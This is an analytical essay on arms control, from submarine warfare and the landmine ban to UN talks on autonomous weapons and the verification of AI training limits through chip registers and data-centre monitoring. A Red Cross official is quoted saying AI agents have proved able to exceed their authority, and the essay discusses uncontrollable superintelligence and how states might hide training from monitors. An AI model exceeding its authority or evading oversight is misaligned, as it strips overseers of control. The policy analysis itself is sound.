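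German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. In February 1915, in response to a British blockade, Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. A submarine sank the liner Lusitania that May, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. After American protests, Germany limited its attacks somewhat later that year, and on and off through 1916. But in January 1917 it decided to resume unrestricted attacks, hoping to break the stalemate, and by April it was at war with the United States.

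States reaffirmed the old rules on submarine warfare in 1930 and 1936. In World War II, Germany ordered its submarines to obey them but began making exceptions within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The rules asked states to give up most of the value of a very effective weapon, and following them could get a crew killed. The proposed limits on autonomous weapons have a similar weakness. An army facing jamming, for example, will be tempted to drop a rule that a person must approve each attack. Limits on the area and duration of an attack may be easier to keep, because a crew can set them before launch.

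### Landmines and the Ottawa Convention

States also tried to regulate mines before banning them. A 1980 protocol to the CCW required armies to keep mines away from civilians, for instance by fencing and marking minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. In 1997, after a long campaign by non-profits, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines completely.

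The convention's members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured about 25,000 people in 1999, 3,300 in 2013 and 5,700 in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest number since 2020.

These figures show the effect of the ban only roughly. The early figure is probably an estimate of all victims, while the later ones count recorded cases. They also include people hurt by other unexploded munitions, and they rise and fall with the number of wars. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports 1,891 victims in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025. Neither country has joined the convention, and together they account for half the total.

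Until 2025, no member had left the landmine ban treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, citing the growing threat from Russia. Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* reports that Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk wants to be able to mine Poland's eastern borders quickly. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and its factories could start production as early as the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

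Ukraine had a harder legal problem, because a member can't complete its withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty during a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, given Russia's extensive use of mines. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of parliament, argued that Ukraine could not remain bound while its enemy faced no restrictions. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and that Ukraine has broken it by making and using mines, including some delivered by drones.

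Lebanon is a counterexample. It joined the Mine Ban Treaty in May 2026, during an armed conflict, after years of citing its security situation as a reason not to. But Lebanon had never produced or exported anti-personnel mines and has many left to clear, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). It had less to give up than Poland, which faces a possible invasion across a long land border.

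People draw opposite lessons from the restrictions on landmines. Scharre and Lamberth consider the CCW's rules a miserable failure and the Ottawa Convention's complete ban mostly a success. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* uses the amended 1996 version of the CCW's rules to argue that China, Russia and the United States are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. None of the three has joined the Ottawa Convention. A ban does little to restrain states that stay outside it, as the paper argues, but Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that regulation may not restrain them either.

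### Would states have held back anyway?

Most of the bans that lasted applied to weapons that armies didn't value much. Watts suspects that the bans on chemical and biological weapons may reflect the weapons' ineffectiveness as much as their cruelty. If so, a state might comply fully with a ban and still behave just as it would have without one. This is a selection effect, because states ban the weapons they were least likely to use.

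Suppose that a fraction C of states complies with a ban, and that a fraction C₀ would have avoided the weapon anyway. If every state that wanted the weapon is equally dangerous, the fraction of harm that the ban prevents is

e = (C − C₀) / (1 − C₀)

This is the same e as in the earlier formula for total risk. The table assumes that 95 of 100 states comply.

| States that would have avoided the weapon anyway | Harm the ban prevents (e) |
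|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 95% |
| 50 of 100 | 90% |
| 90 of 100 | 50% |
| 95 of 100 | 0% |

A ban with 95% compliance could therefore be preventing nearly all the harm or none of it. Telling which requires looking for states that wanted a weapon and gave it up, or that changed their behaviour when the rule changed.

Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, provide more evidence of this kind than blinding lasers and biological weapons, which provide little. Police forces use them widely because they stop an attacker quickly and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have mostly avoided them in war since a ban in 1899, and the reason can't be that the bullets are useless. Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, sees the same ban as an example of how fragile such law is when enforcement is weak. The US military does use these bullets in some operations,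 such as hostage rescues.

In the Second World War, the same governments feared both gas and the bombing of cities, but only the simpler rule, against gas, survived. This suggests that a clear rule can add to deterrence. It doesn't show that the rule required a treaty, since governments might have settled on "no gas" without one.

The landmine ban provides perhaps the best evidence of what weapons bans achieve. Poland and Finland left the treaty so they could rearm with mines, which they would not have needed to do if it had not restrained them. The United States never joined, but in 2014 it promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. It abandoned its limits in 2025. The ban seems to have changed what governments did while mines were moderately useful to them, but to have stopped restraining several when they expected to need mines to survive.

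A ban on a weapon that nobody wants today can still matter if the weapon becomes more valuable later, because a government that has destroyed its stocks and closed its factories needs time to rebuild them. The delay may be almost zero for autonomous weapons if a software update can restore the banned function.

### Less suffering or less catastrophe

Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) explains that campaigners for the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions wanted above all to protect civilians. By that standard, a treaty that prevents a few thousand deaths and injuries a year is a great achievement, but eliminating every landmine would barely change the chance of a great-power war.

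The first table's column on arms races and stability is more relevant to catastrophic risk. It lists eight successes, but five of these kept weapons out of places where the great powers had little use for them (Antarctica, the moon, outer space, the seabed and several nuclear-free zones). Two more cover anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which the superpowers chose not to deploy in large numbers. The last is the series of limits on nuclear arsenals that ended with New START. All four agreements that lapsed or collapsed limited weapons that great powers valued: warships, missile defences, medium-range missiles, and conventional forces in Europe.

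Temporary limits can still be worth having. While they lasted, the nuclear treaties cut two enormous arsenals during some dangerous decades, so a war would have been less destructive.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is the strongest example of a restriction that may have reduced catastrophic risk. Many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. The forecast may have been too pessimistic, and alliances with nuclear powers gave some countries another reason not to build their own. Even so, the treaty very likely made some difference, and the weapon that states gave up was clearly valuable.

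Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of this success to the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon. An agreement to limit the spread of missiles and drones has done much worse, because many more countries learned to make drones. Training the most advanced AI models still takes rare chips and huge data centres, so it is closer to building a nuclear weapon than a drone. But once someone publishes a model's parameters, copying the model is easier than building any drone.

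## Why rival states accept or refuse a ban

If a weapon is hard to build, fewer states have to agree to give it up. But those few still have to trust one another, and each may hope to be the only one that keeps it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when an agreement between two rivals would hold.

### Two rivals and a new weapon

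Suppose that states A and B each decide whether to arm themselves with a new weapon or to hold back. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. All the numbers are invented, and zero is the result if both hold back. This weapon could decide a war:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 0 by holding back. If B arms, A loses 2 by arming and 6 by holding back. So A arms whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with −2, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. A promise alone doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it.

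The next weapon is less useful. If only one state has it, that state gains a small advantage, but the expense, the accidents and the anger of other states outweigh that advantage.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A arms** | −1, −4 | −2, −2 |

Here A prefers to hold back if B holds back, and to arm if B arms. An agreement can last if each side trusts the other enough. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is −4(1 − p) from holding back and −p − 2(1 − p) from arming. Holding back is better if p is more than 2/3. If A had better defences, so that its payoff from facing the weapon unarmed was −2.5 instead of −4, p would only have to exceed 1/3.

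Whether states are in the first table or the second depends mostly on how much the weapon adds to what armies already have, and on what drawbacks it has for its owner even when no other state has it. A danger that arises only when both sides are armed has much less effect. If the −2 in the first table became −5, both states would be worse off but would still arm, because −5 is better than −6. They would stop only if the danger grew so great that a government would rather be unarmed against an armed enemy than have both sides armed. An accidental war between two fleets of drones is largely a danger of this kind, so it gives governments a reason to want a ban but not to hold back alone.

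Superintelligence may be different, because a system that nobody can control would threaten the state that built it, even if no rival had one. A government that believes this faces the payoffs in the second table, while one that expects to control superintelligence and win with it faces those in the first. A state may be better off keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions whatever its rival does.

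### Repeated dealings, reprisals and a third state

States face the choice again every year, so a cheat may pay for it later. Suppose both states in the first table hold back until one arms, and from the next year both stay armed for good. The cheat gains 4 once and then loses 2 every year. If a government gives each year a fraction w of the weight of the year before, cheating doesn't pay when

2w / (1 − w) ≥ 4

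which means that w is at least 2/3. If the other side takes an extra year to notice, the cheat gains 4 twice, and w has to be at least about 0.82. None of this helps if a government expects the first year's advantage to win the war.

Fear of reprisal works faster, but it mostly deters use. If using the weapon first would bring a reprisal that lowers the attacker's payoff by 5, the 4 in the first table becomes −1. Fear of reprisal seems to have discouraged the use of gas in the Second World War. However, a state that destroys its stocks can't retaliate in kind. The victim also has to know that the attacker broke the rule, and a drone that chose its own target may look just like one whose pilot chose the target.

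A third state can ruin an agreement that two others want. Suppose C arms whatever A and B do, and A must make the same choice toward both rivals. In the second table, if B holds back, A loses 4 by holding back too (all against C), but only 3 by arming (1 against B and 2 against C). So A arms. B then faces two armed rivals and arms as well. This happens only if C threatens A, which is why Russia's refusal to join the landmine treaty mattered far more to Finland than to New Zealand.

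For an army already at war, the choice about autonomous weapons resembles the one in the first table. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports that military planners hope these weapons will keep soldiers out of danger and make decisions faster than people can. In Ukraine, self-guidance also lets weapons keep working despite jamming. An army that can add autonomy with a software update risks less by holding back, because it can quickly catch up with a rival that cheats. But the rival can cheat just as quickly, without building anything that would give a warning.

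### From discussion to an instrument, 2013–2026

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) reproduces the December 2016 decision by the treaty's Fifth Review Conference to set up the group of governmental experts. Twenty-six countries wanted a complete ban by 2018. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* names Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main countries that kept the talks from becoming formal negotiations.

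The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that any deal is likely to rest on a low common denominator. The consensus rule assures military powers that nobody can outvote them, and without it they might not attend. But it also tends to produce agreements that require those powers to give up nothing.

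The official mandates show how slowly the talks moved. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later, members told them to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

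The experts adopted those elements on 4 September 2026. Besides the definition, they agreed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and they included restrictions on weapons that can't comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states cut parts of earlier drafts to reach agreement, partly because Russia and the United States insisted. The final text no longer refers to design and development, to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

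These cuts matter more for catastrophic risk than for protecting civilians. The law of war governs how armies fight and barely addresses whether a war starts. Predictability would also do more than any other property to keep two automated forces from triggering each other.

Human Rights Watch nonetheless thought the text was a good enough basis for a treaty. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW members, about 55% of the membership. Before the Seventh Review Conference in November, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

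The conference opened on 16 November and stalled before noon, when Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners suspected Russia of trying to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that Russia raised the same objection in 2023 and forced the CCW's whole annual meeting into informal session.

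Members reached a compromise early on 21 November, agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Conference president Julien Thöni said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts may recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

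The 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate", but what the experts are asked to elaborate has changed from possible measures to elements of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. That is real progress, though it took five years, and a state that dislikes the result can still accept the text in 2028 and refuse to make it binding.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block its non-binding resolutions. It first took up autonomous weapons in 2023. The rows below show votes of the full Assembly, except the last, which shows a vote in its First Committee. That committee handles disarmament and includes every member state.

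| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution called for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| October 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiating an instrument |

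The first two results come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the third from the UN General Assembly's record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the last from The Straits Times. Small changes between rows mean little, because attendance varies. In 2025 the committee approved its text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly then gave the text eight more votes in favour.

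Support has therefore stayed about the same while the request has become much more demanding. The opposition has changed more. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2026, the five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. All but Belarus have nuclear weapons. China abstained both times.

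### What the main states want

**The United States** did not oppose or abstain on the 2023 resolution, which asked only for a report, but it has consistently resisted a treaty. In 2021 it pointed to the benefits of autonomous weapons, including their precision, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. If a more precise weapon kills fewer bystanders, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. This argument is serious where the alternative is an unguided shell. But precision doesn't remove the risk of escalation, since two forces with precise weapons can still start a war by mistake. American policy already requires human judgement over the use of force, so the United States may object less to the principle than to losing the freedom to change that policy.

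**Russia** says it supports the CCW, and it voted against the 2023 resolution on the grounds that the text would undermine the CCW's expert group. That is consistent with wanting to keep the talks in the one forum where it has a veto. Russia also appears to be using these weapons in a war it is fighting, so a ban would require it to give up something it values now.

**Israel** abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2026. It also opposed the push for binding rules at the November conference, according to Khaama Press. Israel makes the Harpy and other weapons a treaty might restrict, and it would trust few of its neighbours to comply. These two factors probably explain much of its position.

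**China** says it would favour a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. She calls this a calculated ambiguity. It lets China appear more cooperative than the United States without promising anything, while leaving it free to join if its rivals do.

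**India** opposed a treaty in 2021 and voted against the 2023 resolution, but it was not one of the five states that voted against in 2026. Concern about China is probably one of its reasons. If India gave up these weapons and China did not commit to do the same, India would be in the position of state A when state C arms.

**The states that want a treaty** include far more than the seven that made the November proposal. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press. Many, though not all, would give up little because they have no such weapons and no armed rival close to getting them. Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's reporting. It may expect a protocol to permit the drones it relies on, or hope that it would restrain Russia.

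In the 2024 and 2025 General Assembly resolutions, states cited not only harm to civilians but also the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. These additional dangers are the most relevant to catastrophe, but the experts in Geneva have narrowed their text to the conduct of war.

**The Red Cross** argues mainly from the law of war and ethics. It wants people to keep control over the use of force and never hand decisions about life and death to machines. It asked for binding rules within a year and called the November outcome a missed opportunity. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told Excélsior that rules had become urgent partly because AI agents have proved able to exceed their authority.

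### Would China use an agreement to get ahead?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the strongest claim against agreements with China. They argue that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. First, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. Second, China is behind in the most capable models and the chips to run them, so anything that slows everyone else helps it catch up. They compare this strategy to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet behaviour in the Cold War.

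In the first table, this is the cell in which one side gets 4 and the other −6. It has happened before, most clearly with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Dodge and Hochberg also think that checking compliance would be almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article in which this claim appears.)

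That argument is about AI in general and doesn't apply well to autonomous weapons. A government that planned to gain from a treaty on these weapons would presumably be pressing for one, but China has abstained. China could change its position if it saw an advantage.

How much the United States would lose if China cheated also depends on what the treaty requires. If it required only the senior review and human judgement that the Pentagon already imposes on itself, Chinese cheating would leave the United States no worse off than it is today, and any Chinese compliance would be a gain. A treaty that required the United States to scrap weapons it relied on would be much riskier. Even then, a right to withdraw would limit the damage if American forces could restore the banned function quickly.

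This reply is weaker for a ban on developing superintelligence, because a state might never recover from a rival's secret one-year lead, and slowing the leader is the whole purpose of the agreement. Someone could reasonably accept a treaty with China on autonomous weapons but reject one on superintelligence, or accept the second only with far better monitoring.

### A treaty with the military powers or without them

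Campaigners have long wanted to move negotiations out of the CCW if it can't produce a treaty. After the 2021 conference failed, Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called for willing states to lead an outside process like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9* came to a similar conclusion that year. Willing states could negotiate through the General Assembly or at a conference of their own, and adopt a treaty by majority vote. The treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

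A treaty that includes the military powers would cover most of the dangerous weapons but have weak rules, while one without them could have strong rules but would cover few of the weapons. A treaty's effect is roughly its members' share of the harm multiplied by the fraction of that share its rules prevent. In these invented figures, non-members cause most of the risk of a great-power war but only 60% of the harm to civilians.

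| Kind of harm | Treaty | Members' share | Fraction prevented | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | With the powers | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Great-power war | Without them | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Harm to civilians | With the powers | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Harm to civilians | Without them | 40% | 90% | 36% |

A treaty among willing states could plausibly protect many civilians. Its members could ban weapons that target people, stop their companies from making or exporting them, and make it harder for armed groups to buy them. It could also influence states outside it, as the landmine treaty did for a time with the United States. But the most dangerous clashes would be between states that hadn't joined, such as the United States and China, and strict rules in Austria and Mexico would do almost nothing to prevent those clashes.

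Including the powers has no advantage, however, if they will join only a treaty that merely restates existing law. The 15% in the table would then be close to zero, and the treaty of the willing would be better on both counts. The September elements are uncomfortably close to such a treaty.

States can work through the CCW and also start a separate process. They strengthened the CCW's rules on mines in 1996, and the willing ones banned anti-personnel mines the next year. If willing states started a separate process now, Russia or the United States might use it as an excuse to abandon the talks in Geneva. If they wait until 2028, armies will have two more years to build these weapons into their plans, and in the first table that means states give up more with every later concession.

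A narrow agreement between two or three rivals may reduce the risk of a great-power war more than either treaty would, and it wouldn't need 128 states to consent. The United States and China could agree, for example, that in peacetime no uncrewed vessel may fire near the other's ships without a person's approval. Neither would gain much by breaking that rule, because there is no battle to win, and a mistaken attack could start a war even if only one side had such vessels. Their situation is therefore the one in the second table, where they have to trust each other but don't have to give up a weapon that could decide a war.

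## How compliance could be checked

States will trust each other more easily if they can check each other's activities, but being checked also carries risks. For example, an inspector who visits a naval base to count uncrewed vessels will also see how the base defends itself.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the risk that inspectors would learn things that could help an enemy win a war. States often refuse inspections for this reason. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, they argue, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

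### Enough monitoring, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may secretly build a weapon and state A tries to find out. A can rely on its own spies and satellites, or B can admit inspectors. If A relies on its own intelligence, a deal is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The symbols mean the following:

- k is what B pays for one period of secret arming.
- λ is the chance that this effort produces the weapon within the period.
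- τ is the chance that A's monitoring reveals the effort.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon.
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses before then.
- S is what the two states together gain by keeping the deal.
- δ, a number below 1, is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one.

The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, because A can reward compliance with at most S and withdraws the reward if B gets the weapon or A detects the attempt. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. A deal is therefore harder to reach if B could build the weapon quickly or the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power.

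If A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But what they learn also improves A's chances in a war. The level of monitoring therefore has to lie between two limits:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

State B would cheat if the level of inspection were below τ_min. If it were above τ_max, state A would gain more by exploiting what its inspectors had learned than by keeping the deal. When τ_min is higher than τ_max, no level of inspection prevents both. A neutral inspector who reported only whether B was complying could in principle solve this, but both states would have to trust the inspector.

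Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

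Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so admitting inspectors could have endangered him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and safety, the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to know, because the United States wanted Saddam gone and might have invaded anyway.

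Their Cold War cases include the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device used under the treaty that measured neutrons to distinguish two missiles that looked identical. They point out that AI has no comparable test, because no physical measurement shows in advance what harm a system might do.

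These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and had to judge how serious each government thought the risk was. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the risks of inspection may not have caused all that spending.

### Telling military technology from civilian

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when a technology is hard to distinguish,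 and they learn more secrets during inspections when it is highly integrated.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits and relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
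| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: most states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: no agreements to limit them |

They call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors to find the secret Soviet weapons programme.

Satellites are an example of a technology that entered the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet economies had begun to depend on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

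Soviet missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree to freeze their missile numbers, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for space missions. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two countries agreed to limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the change in the missiles. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

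Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". This is a forecast, because their 24 technologies didn't include AI or anything else that only improves other weapons. It also concerns AI in general, while the restricted categories differ greatly in what an inspector would need to see.

### Autonomous weapons

A software update can let a piloted drone choose its own targets, so a permitted drone and a banned one may differ only by a few lines of code.

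A ban on the software itself looks almost impossible to verify. Inspectors would have to read the software, confirm that every drone in the fleet was running that version, and return after each update. An army could restore the forbidden version as soon as they left. Inspectors would also learn how the drone recognises its targets, which would help an enemy disguise those targets.

Inspectors could count the armed drones leaving a factory without reading any code, which would allow a treaty to limit the size of fleets. Such a limit might do more to prevent mass killing than a rule about how each drone picks its target. But Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspecting even a civilian drone factory would show an enemy how much a country could produce in wartime and which plants to bomb. Counting is also much harder when a country makes two million drones a year, as Ukraine did in 2024.

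A treaty could require every armed drone to have a working communication link. Inspectors could test the link from the outside, and finding a drone without one, like the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, would be strong evidence of a violation. But having a link doesn't prove that anybody uses it, and a drone may be programmed to choose its own target once jamming cuts the link.

States could also invite observers to tests. A test could show that a drone turns back at the edge of its permitted area or breaks off an attack when its operator tells it to, but the result would apply only to the software loaded that day.

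Records of attacks may be the most practical thing to check. An army could record who approved each target and when, and store the records in a form that reveals later changes. After a disputed attack, it could show an investigator one record without handing over the whole fleet's software. It could also refuse to share the record or forge it, but wreckage might contradict a forgery, since investigators in Ukraine could examine the code a drone carried.

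Checking records fits Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that states regulate behaviour when they can't verify limits on the technology. They acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage. That is too late to prevent a massacre, but checking records might still help after a clash between two drone fleets, if one government could quickly show the other that nobody had ordered the attack.

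### Nuclear launch rules

To confirm that no machine can launch a nuclear weapon by itself, inspectors would have to trace every route from a warning sensor to a launch order. They would need to see the software, the communication lines, the procedure crews use to verify orders, and the plan in case the leaders die. An enemy who knew all this might be able to block retaliation or forge an order. Even with this access, inspectors couldn't rule out a separate program that the state would load only in a crisis.

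Most countries let inspectors into their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe explain that countries can tolerate this because the plants are isolated from the rest of their armed forces, so an inspector learns little about anything else. But a nuclear command system holds the secrets on which the nuclear deterrent depends, and the Pentagon's plan to connect its own to the network for conventional war would expose even more to an inspector.

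A narrow launch rule may need hardly any inspection, though. If a state gains almost nothing by automating the launch decision, W − V is small, and even poor monitoring satisfies Coe and Vaynman's condition. A wider rule on warnings and advice would restrict systems that armed forces value, so rivals would want to verify compliance but would probably not let each other do so.

### Restricted models and large training runs

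Rules about what public models may do are the easiest to check, because anyone can ask a public model for help with a cyberattack and see whether it refuses. The answer reveals very little about how the model works. Such tests don't show what approved users or the developer's own staff do with a less restricted version, or whether somebody has removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

A limit on training is harder to check, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prohibit the largest runs and rely on three kinds of monitoring.

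One way to check compliance is to track chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to give the agreement's technical body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. Each country would also have to update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies are involved in making advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Scher and colleagues concede that China is building its own supply chain.

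Once the chips are in a declared data centre, inspectors and cameras would watch them continuously. Monitors could measure the centre's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow finished models to run.

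The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Few governments would sign without this concession, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at these sites.

The last kind of monitoring would be built into the chips. A secure chip could report what it was doing or let the agreement's council switch it off remotely. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it would take another two to five years to make such mechanisms reliable against a capable state that feared getting caught. Adding them to existing chips might take one or two years more.

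The measures are at very different stages:

| Measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| Finding the largest data centres by their size and power use | Possible now |
| National export controls on chips and chip-making machines | In force in some countries |
| Chips that securely report their own use | Early development in late 2025 |
| Methods for proving a claim about computing while revealing little else | Researchers had tried them on six limited tasks by August 2026 |
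| International chip register, monitored chip factories, foreign inspectors in data centres | Proposals |

The six tasks come from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the national-security site War on the Rocks. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, says it is still conjecture whether such methods would work against a state.

He places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big and conspicuous, but the same cluster may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI work and that no economy depends on superintelligence before it exists. A state could protect many of its secrets by keeping military AI out of the data centres that inspectors visit. Their argument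 answers Vaynman and Volpe's forecast well as long as training superintelligence requires enormous data centres. Katzke and Futerman admit that the argument would weaken if developers could spread the work across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

### Three warnings from nuclear arms control

Daley examines a more modest agreement than MIRI's. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. He warns of three ways even this could fail.

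The information that proves compliance also reveals secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

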